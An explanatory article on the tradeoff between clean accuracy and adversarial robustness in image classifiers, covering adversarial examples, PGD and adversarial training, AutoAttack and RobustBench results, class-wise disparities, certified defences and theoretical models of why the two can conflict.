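# The tradeoff between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

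## What do clean accuracy and adversarial robustness mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers usually build one by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its labels match the correct ones on a large set of training pictures. They then measure its test accuracy, which is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a separate set not used in training. Networks built this way score well, but someone who knows the parameters can nearly always make the network mislabel a picture it used to get right by changing the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Some training methods make networks much more resistant to such changes, but the resulting networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and this is the tradeoff between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness.

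### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every picture they tried, on every network. AlexNet, a well-known photo-recognition network of the time, labelled the altered copies of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. Accuracy on handwritten digits was still 51% with noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while a tailored change about one-sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

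In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to an image can mislead a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction that favours the wrong label shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε, and even a small picture of a digit has 784 pixels. Random noise mostly cancels out because it raises the total at some pixels and lowers it at others. In their best-known example, which reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduce, the network GoogLeNet labelled a panda "gibbon" after each pixel changed by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

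The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Most papers use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value. An 8-bit colour image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. Papers often rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 then appears as 0.031. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale lets the attacker change a single value by half its range or make much smaller changes across the whole image.

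Researchers choose these budgets so that no change within them should alter the correct label. The budgets are conventions, and they are narrow enough that a small rotation of the picture can easily exceed them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. The accuracies here are for networks with standard training, which uses only unaltered examples. The CIFAR-100 figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the others come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

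- MNIST contains handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. A small network reaches 99.3%. The images are almost pure black and white, which is why the usual ℓ∞ budget is a generous 0.3 of the full range.
- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories. A good network reaches 95%, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.
- CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photograph in 100 categories, with the same budget. A comparable network reaches about 81%.
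- ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. A strong network of the late 2010s reached 78%, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

### Two objectives

Training needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the expected loss small, over pictures x and labels y drawn from some distribution D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

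Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set beside it the expected adversarial loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Adversarial robustness measures a model's average performance over pictures after an attacker sees each picture and adds the perturbation δ that does the most damage within the budget.

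Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Many papers call it standard or natural accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. Because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, a model's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy.

The tradeoff concerns the clean accuracy of two different models, though it is easy to confuse with that gap within one model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a clean accuracy of 87.3% for a robust CIFAR-10 network and 95.2% for the same architecture under standard training. Robust training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points in that case.

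### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Finding the inner maximum in the adversarial objective by brute force is infeasible. At a budget of 8/255, most pixel values have 17 allowed settings each, and the attacker would have to try every combination across the image. Attacks therefore follow the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of the full size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign and called this the fast gradient sign method.

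Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta))\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The attack recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. (It is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Suppose the red value of 120 is again the original, the random start puts it at 125, and its gradient stays positive. The first step brings it to 127. The second would bring it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

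To test how good the maxima found by this procedure are, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks trained with their method but badly for some others.

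Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is to find the parameters that minimise the loss that the attacker maximises, which is a min-max problem.

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands, to get a damaging version of each picture.
3. Compute the loss on those altered pictures, with the original labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it.
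4. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the network has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3 by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its assumptions don't strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

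Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per update takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as a standard training update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduces this by using one backward pass for both the perturbation and the parameter update. But *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that this variant still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours, respectively, for standard training.

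### Why attacks give only an upper bound

One successful perturbation proves that a model fails on a picture, but proving that the model is robust there requires ruling out every perturbation in the budget, which is intractable to do exactly for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore attack the model and report the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues note that these are often far below the true value.

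Accuracy against a particular attack can be a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

Many early defences looked strong because they made attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. For example, a defence might round pixel values coarsely before passing them to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Athalye and colleagues named this problem obfuscated gradients and found ways around it. For the rounding defence, the attacker runs the image forwards through the defence as normal, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing, which is approximately true. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading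 machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9% for the defences on their own, and partly broke the seventh. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD can also overestimate robustness when the defender hasn't deliberately obstructed it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but can make the gradient of this loss round to zero in a computer's finite arithmetic, so a network may look robust merely because its scores are large.

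AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because one attack can fail on a model where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB did not lower accuracy, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44% and the full set cut it to 18.50%.

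Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give deterministic answers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Among CIFAR-10 models that kept substantial robustness, the largest drop was from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack can also change how faster training methods compare with PGD training. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes "free" training as matching PGD training when PGD is the attack. But in the AutoAttack results of *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), free training reached 40.23% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 46.95% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, free training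 fell to zero, while PGD training reached 22.29%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and perturbation budgets, and its maintainers rerun each evaluation. Entries list clean accuracy next to robust accuracy and are marked if the model used extra training data. If someone finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower figure too. It excludes models that have zero gradients, answer at random or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard test of them is reliable. This rule is sensible, but it leaves out whole families of defence. Bunzel counted 186 entries in the four main tracks, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack remains the common benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the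 most reliable. Croce and Hein themselves recommended it as a minimum test, so even these robust accuracies are upper bounds, though tighter than those from weaker attacks.

### How the question arose

Early work gave little reason to expect adversarial training to lower clean accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues found that mixing adversarial examples into training seemed to lower a small network's test error on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack that was fast enough to use during training. It cut the error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and in their first experiment the error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training therefore looked like an especially good form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures, and one might expect it to help everywhere.

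The 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues fit that view less well. Their robust MNIST network lost little clean accuracy, scoring 98.8% compared with 99.2% under standard training, but the loss was clear on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. A year later, Tsipras and colleagues argued that clean accuracy and robustness may conflict however well a network is trained. They proved that the two do conflict in a simple artificial task, even with unlimited data.

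## How much clean accuracy does robust training cost?

The accuracy loss from robust training is the clean accuracy of a comparable model with standard training minus that of the robust model, in percentage points. Estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers disagree about which model counts as comparable. Results are easiest to interpret when experiments train one architecture several times on the same data and vary only the training method and the perturbation budget.

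### An early controlled measurement

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues tested how robust training affects clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a small network that reached 92.20% clean accuracy under standard training. They trained the same architecture against PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets. They also trained versions on batches of half clean and half perturbed images, to check whether accuracy fell only because the network never saw clean images.

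| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, half-and-half | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, half-and-half | Robust accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% | 0.00% |

Full adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at the smallest perturbation budget, 5.7 at the middle one and 12.6 at the largest, so the loss slightly more than doubled each time the budget doubled. At the largest budget, 8/255, the robust network mislabelled about one clean picture in five, compared with one in thirteen for the standard network. Under attack, the robust network classified 42% of pictures correctly, while the standard network classified none correctly.

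Adding clean images to the training batches raised clean accuracy (by 5.2 points at 8/255) but lowered robust accuracy (by 4.4 points). Clean accuracy at that perturbation size was still 7.5 points below the standard network's, so the lack of clean images in training explains only part of the drop in clean accuracy.

Adversarial training has almost no effect on clean accuracy when the attacker's perturbation budget is small enough. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.08, but by 16.5 points with a budget of about 1.25. On MNIST, clean accuracy was essentially unchanged with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 (99.36%, compared with 99.31% for standard training) and fell by 1.9 points with the usual budget of 0.3. Adversarial training could also raise clean accuracy when the training set was very small.

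These numbers come from a small network and a PGD attack that predates AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high. The clean accuracies depend on the network but not on the attack used for testing. Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy at the same 8/255 budget with a larger network.

### Which standard model is the right comparison?

Bunzel extended the comparison to 186 robust models from RobustBench. Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy the same network would reach with standard training, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether robust training lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel therefore compared each robust model with several baselines, including the best standard model published for the dataset, the median published model, the best one available by the year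 the robust model appeared, and a standard model with the same architecture.

The gap in clean accuracy depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.0 points below the best published standard model, at 99.50%. On ImageNet, robust models trail the best standard model by 17.9 points on average but the median standard model by only 9.5, because published standard models range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model from the same year hardly changes the result, since standard models on the CIFAR datasets were already close to today's records by 2019 or 2020.

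The gap to the best model is useful to someone choosing whether to deploy a robust model or the most accurate one available. But it also reflects differences in architecture and training data. A baseline with the same architecture gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training. Bunzel found published figures for the exact architecture of 90 robust models, which gives the following losses in percentage points.

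| Dataset and budget | Robust models with an exact match | Mean accuracy cost | Range | Mean gap of all robust models to the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 41 of 98 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 9 of 20 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 of 38 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 of 30 | 8.5 | −0.4 to 20.5 | 17.9 |

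A drop of 7.9 points roughly triples the number of mistakes on CIFAR-10, from four per hundred pictures for the typical baseline to about twelve for the robust model. The drop is larger on CIFAR-100, where a network must separate 100 categories at the same budget. It is smallest on CIFAR-10 against the ℓ2 attacker, whose budget Bunzel considers the weaker threat. The ImageNet range extends below zero because one robust model beat its baseline by 0.39 points.

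### How far to trust the benchmark

Bunzel copied the standard models' accuracies from model collections and from the papers that introduced the architectures instead of training the models himself, so a robust model and its baseline may differ in training recipe as well as in robustness. For WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers that are ten times the usual width, he uses 96.0%, but RobustBench lists a standard model of that architecture at 94.78%. Using the RobustBench figure would reduce the accuracy loss for every robust WideResNet-28-10 by 1.2 points. On ImageNet, his baselines probably understate the loss, because he chose accuracies from the original training recipes over the higher ones from improved recipes.

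For 94 of his 184 architecture matches, Bunzel found no figure for the architecture itself and substituted a related one. Including these substitutes barely changes the averages on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it raises the mean drop in clean accuracy from 14.0 to 17.5 points. At least one of the CIFAR-100 substitutions looks like a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure he uses for the same substitute on CIFAR-10 and far above the 80.75% he gives for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. The mean without substitutes, 14.0 points, is safer to use, although it is based on only ten models.

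Extra training data is another problem, because it can raise the robust model's clean accuracy and the baseline doesn't get it. By Bunzel's count, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models used additional data. Those shares are probably too low for this comparison, because synthetic images don't count as extra data on RobustBench, and its leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million of them. In these cases, the loss of clean accuracy would probably be larger than the benchmark indicates if both networks had the same data.

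Some of the figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The 64% seems to refer to robust accuracy, if it is a real figure at all. The tables agree with the leaderboard, so they are the ones to use.

The exact-match figures support a loss of several points of clean accuracy on all four tracks, but not a precise value for any one track. They are also averages over models from 2018 to 2024, including early methods that later ones have surpassed. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.56%, compared with 93.16% for those published in 2023.

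### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leaderboard's newest entries dated from 2024.

Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 93.60% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced it as a new record. The method starts with an adversarially trained network, here the same WideResNet-94-16, and suppresses small variations of its internal features around their means, which weakens the perturbation. But RobustBench now gives 73.10% as the model's best known robust accuracy, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The lower figure comes from an attack that replaces the gradient of the suppression step with an approximation, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for pixel rounding. RobustBench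 also lowered the *MeanSparse* model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The network it was built on leads that leaderboard, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, Bunzel's top model also uses *MeanSparse*, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. His list omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

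Across the leaderboard's history, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. The 2018 entry from Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on the same list. But the leader is a much larger network and learned from 300 million synthetic images that the standard one didn't have, so the small gap doesn't show that the tradeoff has nearly disappeared. Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for a WideResNet-94-16 with standard training, so how much clean accuracy the leader loses to robust training is unknown. It trails the best standard model of any design by 5.8 points of clean accuracy.

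The tradeoff is easier to see among models of one size. Two WideResNet-28-10 entries from 2023 both trained with millions of synthetic images. One has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, and the other has 92.44% and 67.31%. They differ in method and in the number of images, so this is only suggestive, but the more robust one is again less accurate on clean pictures. (Mixed classifiers, which combine a robust network with a standard one, reach about 95% clean accuracy at close to 70% robust accuracy.)

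### The loss falls unevenly across classes

When robust training lowers clean accuracy by eight or ten points on average, the loss in some classes can be much larger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD at 8/255 and compared the errors class by class. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences between classes.

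| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Added error (points) | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes under standard training negligible, which is too strong, since their standard network already made six times as many mistakes on cats as on cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) describes the pattern better, saying that standard networks already perform unequally across classes and that adversarial training tends to widen the gap. In proportion, cars fared no better than cats, because both error rates roughly tripled.

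Hard classes may lose more accuracy simply because average accuracy has fallen. Xu and colleagues tested that idea on an artificial problem with two equally common classes. Each of d features follows a normal distribution centred on +η for class +1 and −η for class −1. The standard deviation is K times as large for class +1, which makes that class harder to classify. A linear classifier adds up the features and compares the sum with a threshold.

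An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε does the most damage by moving every feature ε towards the other class. The most robust classifier is therefore the one that would be most accurate if the classes were centred on ±(η − ε) instead of ±η. When the centres move closer together, the best threshold shifts towards the harder class. On unaltered data, whose centres are still ±η, the shifted threshold mislabels more of the harder class and less of the easier one.

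Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two features, η = 2, variances of 2 and 1, and a budget of 0.5. With the best possible thresholds, the clean error of the harder class rises from about 1.1% to 1.5%, and that of the easier class falls from about 0.8% to 0.5%. So robust training can widen the gap between classes while barely changing the average error. On CIFAR-10, however, all four classes in the table got worse, and the artificial problem can explain at most why some got worse by more than others.

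In later experiments, robust training also reduced clean accuracy more on the worst classes than on average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports that PGD training lowered the mean clean accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, from 94.57% to 84.03% on CIFAR-10, a loss of 10.5 points. Accuracy on the worst class fell by 22.4 points, from 86.30% to 63.90%. On CIFAR-100, the mean fell by 18.0 points and accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes fell by 24.5. MobileNet-v2, a smaller network designed for phones, lost 18.2 points on average on CIFAR-100 and 31.0 on the worst tenth.

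The same classes also tend to be weak across models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed a guaranteed robustness score for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the models, and "automobile" was the strongest in ten. The models were trained with many different methods, which suggests that the images themselves are a cause. Shah and colleagues also found larger gaps between classes in the more robust models. This result is harder to interpret because they measured the gap as the best class's score minus the worst's, which grows if every score rises by the same proportion.

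Some training methods reduce the disparity between classes by giving more weight to those with the highest loss. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compares several of them on CIFAR-10. Its own method raised AutoAttack accuracy on the worst class from 18.8% to 32.3%, but mean clean accuracy fell from 83.81% to 80.62%. An older method, balanced adversarial training, raised clean accuracy on the worst class from 65.4% to 75.2% and the mean to 86.46%, but mean robust accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The disparity is much smaller on some datasets, such as SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where ordinary adversarial training reached a mean clean accuracy of 92.74% and 87.20% on the worst digit.

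### The price of a guarantee

Certified methods, which prove a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of relying on attacks, usually cost further clean accuracy.

Randomized smoothing shows why the cost grows with the size of the guarantee. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, with p above one half, then no perturbation shorter than R in the ℓ2 norm can change the answer, where

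$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. To double it without making the network any more certain, one has to double the noise to 0.5, which is half the full range of a pixel. The network then has to recognise every picture through that noise, including pictures that nobody has attacked, and the noise hides the finer details that separate similar classes. Less noise would restore clean accuracy, but the guarantee would cover a smaller radius. This method doesn't spare the weak classes either, as Xu and colleagues found when they repeated their comparison with it.

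Other methods train the network so that its output can be provably bounded for every perturbation within the budget. RobustBench includes one such CIFAR-10 model from 2020, with a guarantee at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, and its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the robustness measured by the attack. But the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no guarantee, scores 42 points higher on clean images and also does better under attack, at 44.04%. The certified model has the largest clean-accuracy gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, 54.77 points below the best standard model. It has only five layers, so its small size must account for some of that gap.

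## Can accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data?

The losses in clean accuracy measured so far come from networks of limited size, trained on limited data by imperfect methods, and any of these limits might be the cause. Theorists can remove all of them by specifying the exact distribution of the data and working out its Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest clean accuracy possible. If that classifier is also the most robust, accuracy and robustness don't conflict on that distribution, and any loss in practice must come from training. But for some distributions the Bayes-optimal classifier is easy to attack, and more data or computation can't change that.

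### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple distribution of this kind. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which usually equals the label, and d weak features, which each lean very slightly towards it:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

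With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

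| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes-optimal (weighs all features) | 99.95% | below 1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The attacker needs an even smaller budget when there are more weak features. With a million of them and η = 0.003, the average is just as accurate, and a budget of 0.006 is enough to reverse it.

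### Why high clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy

The table compares only three classifiers, and a cleverer one might seem able to combine 99% clean accuracy with good robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier of any kind has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, and ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy against this attack.

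1. Divide the clean inputs into usual ones, whose strong feature is right, and exceptions, whose strong feature is wrong. Their shares are p and 1 − p. Let a be the classifier's error rate on usual inputs and b its error rate on exceptions, each averaged over the two labels. The clean error rate is then pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ.
2. Attack a usual input with label +1. Its strong feature still points to +1, but its weak features now point to −1. A clean exception with label −1 has exactly the same distribution of features, so the classifier gives +1 equally often in both cases. This answer is right for the attacked input and wrong for the exception. The classifier's accuracy on attacked usual inputs is therefore b.
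3. Attack an exception, and all its features point to the wrong label. It now looks like a usual clean input with the opposite label, so by the same reasoning the classifier's accuracy on attacked exceptions is a.
4. Accuracy under the attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a.
5. Multiply the inequality in step 1 by p/(1 − p). This gives pb + ap²/(1 − p) ≤ δp/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least as large as the accuracy in step 4. That proves the bound.

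When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. Exceptions make up 5% of clean inputs, but inputs that look like them make up 95% of attacked inputs. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features over the strong one on some exceptions, and doing so misclassifies 19 times as many attacked inputs. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

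### Which classifier does training choose?

A second theorem shows that standard training leads to the fragile classifier and adversarial training to the robust one. It applies to a support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the sign of the total. The loss is zero when the total is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Tsipras and colleagues minimised the expected loss over the true distribution, which amounts to training on unlimited data. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1 and assumed p is at most 0.975 and η at least 4/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η must be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the example above.

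Under standard training, the weak features are interchangeable, so the best solution gives them equal weights. They can then be treated as a single combined feature, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and standard deviation 1 when η = 4/√d. If the strong feature had more weight than this combined feature, the inputs with a wrong strong feature would contribute more than 0.0004 to the expected loss. Ignoring the strong feature gives an expected loss below 0.0004. The combined feature must therefore have at least as much weight as the strong one, and it determines nearly every prediction. The trained classifier has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η.

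In adversarial training, a weak feature with weight w adds ηw on average to the score for the correct label, but the attacker can subtract εw, which is at least twice as much. Any weight on a weak feature therefore increases the adversarial loss, and the best solution sets all these weights to zero. The classifier then uses only the strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy both equal p for any budget below 1.

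Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They reported that the adversarially trained classifier scored 70.05% on clean test digits and 74.65% on attacked ones. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

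### Two normal distributions

This distribution was designed to produce a conflict, which leaves open whether more ordinary ones do too. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues studied one of the simplest models in statistics. A share π of the inputs has label +1 and follows a normal distribution centred on a vector μ. The rest have label −1 and follow one centred on −μ. Both distributions have standard deviation 1 in every direction.

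The Bayes-optimal classifier measures how far an input lies along the direction of μ and compares the result with a threshold. If s is the length of μ, the best threshold for clean accuracy is

$$t_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

An ℓ2 attacker in effect moves both centres towards each other by ε, much as the ℓ∞ attacker did in the two-class problem of Xu and colleagues. The most robust classifier therefore uses the same formula with s − ε in place of s (provided ε is smaller than s):

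$$t_{\text{robust}}=\frac{1}{2(s-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If the two classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and both thresholds are zero. The same classifier then has the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, so there is no tradeoff between them. The attack still lowers the classifier's accuracy, from 84.1% to 69.1% when s = 1 and ε = 0.5.

If one class is rarer, the thresholds differ. The attack makes the position of an input less informative, so the best robust classifier relies more on which label is more common. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with s = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. Their formulas give the following accuracies.

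| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, rare class | Clean accuracy, common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, best for clean accuracy | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62.1% | 95.5% |
| 1.39, best for robust accuracy | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 99.1% |

Moving the threshold lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points. The loss is entirely in the rare class. Even then, the robust classifier does only slightly better under attack than always guessing the common label, which would score 80%.

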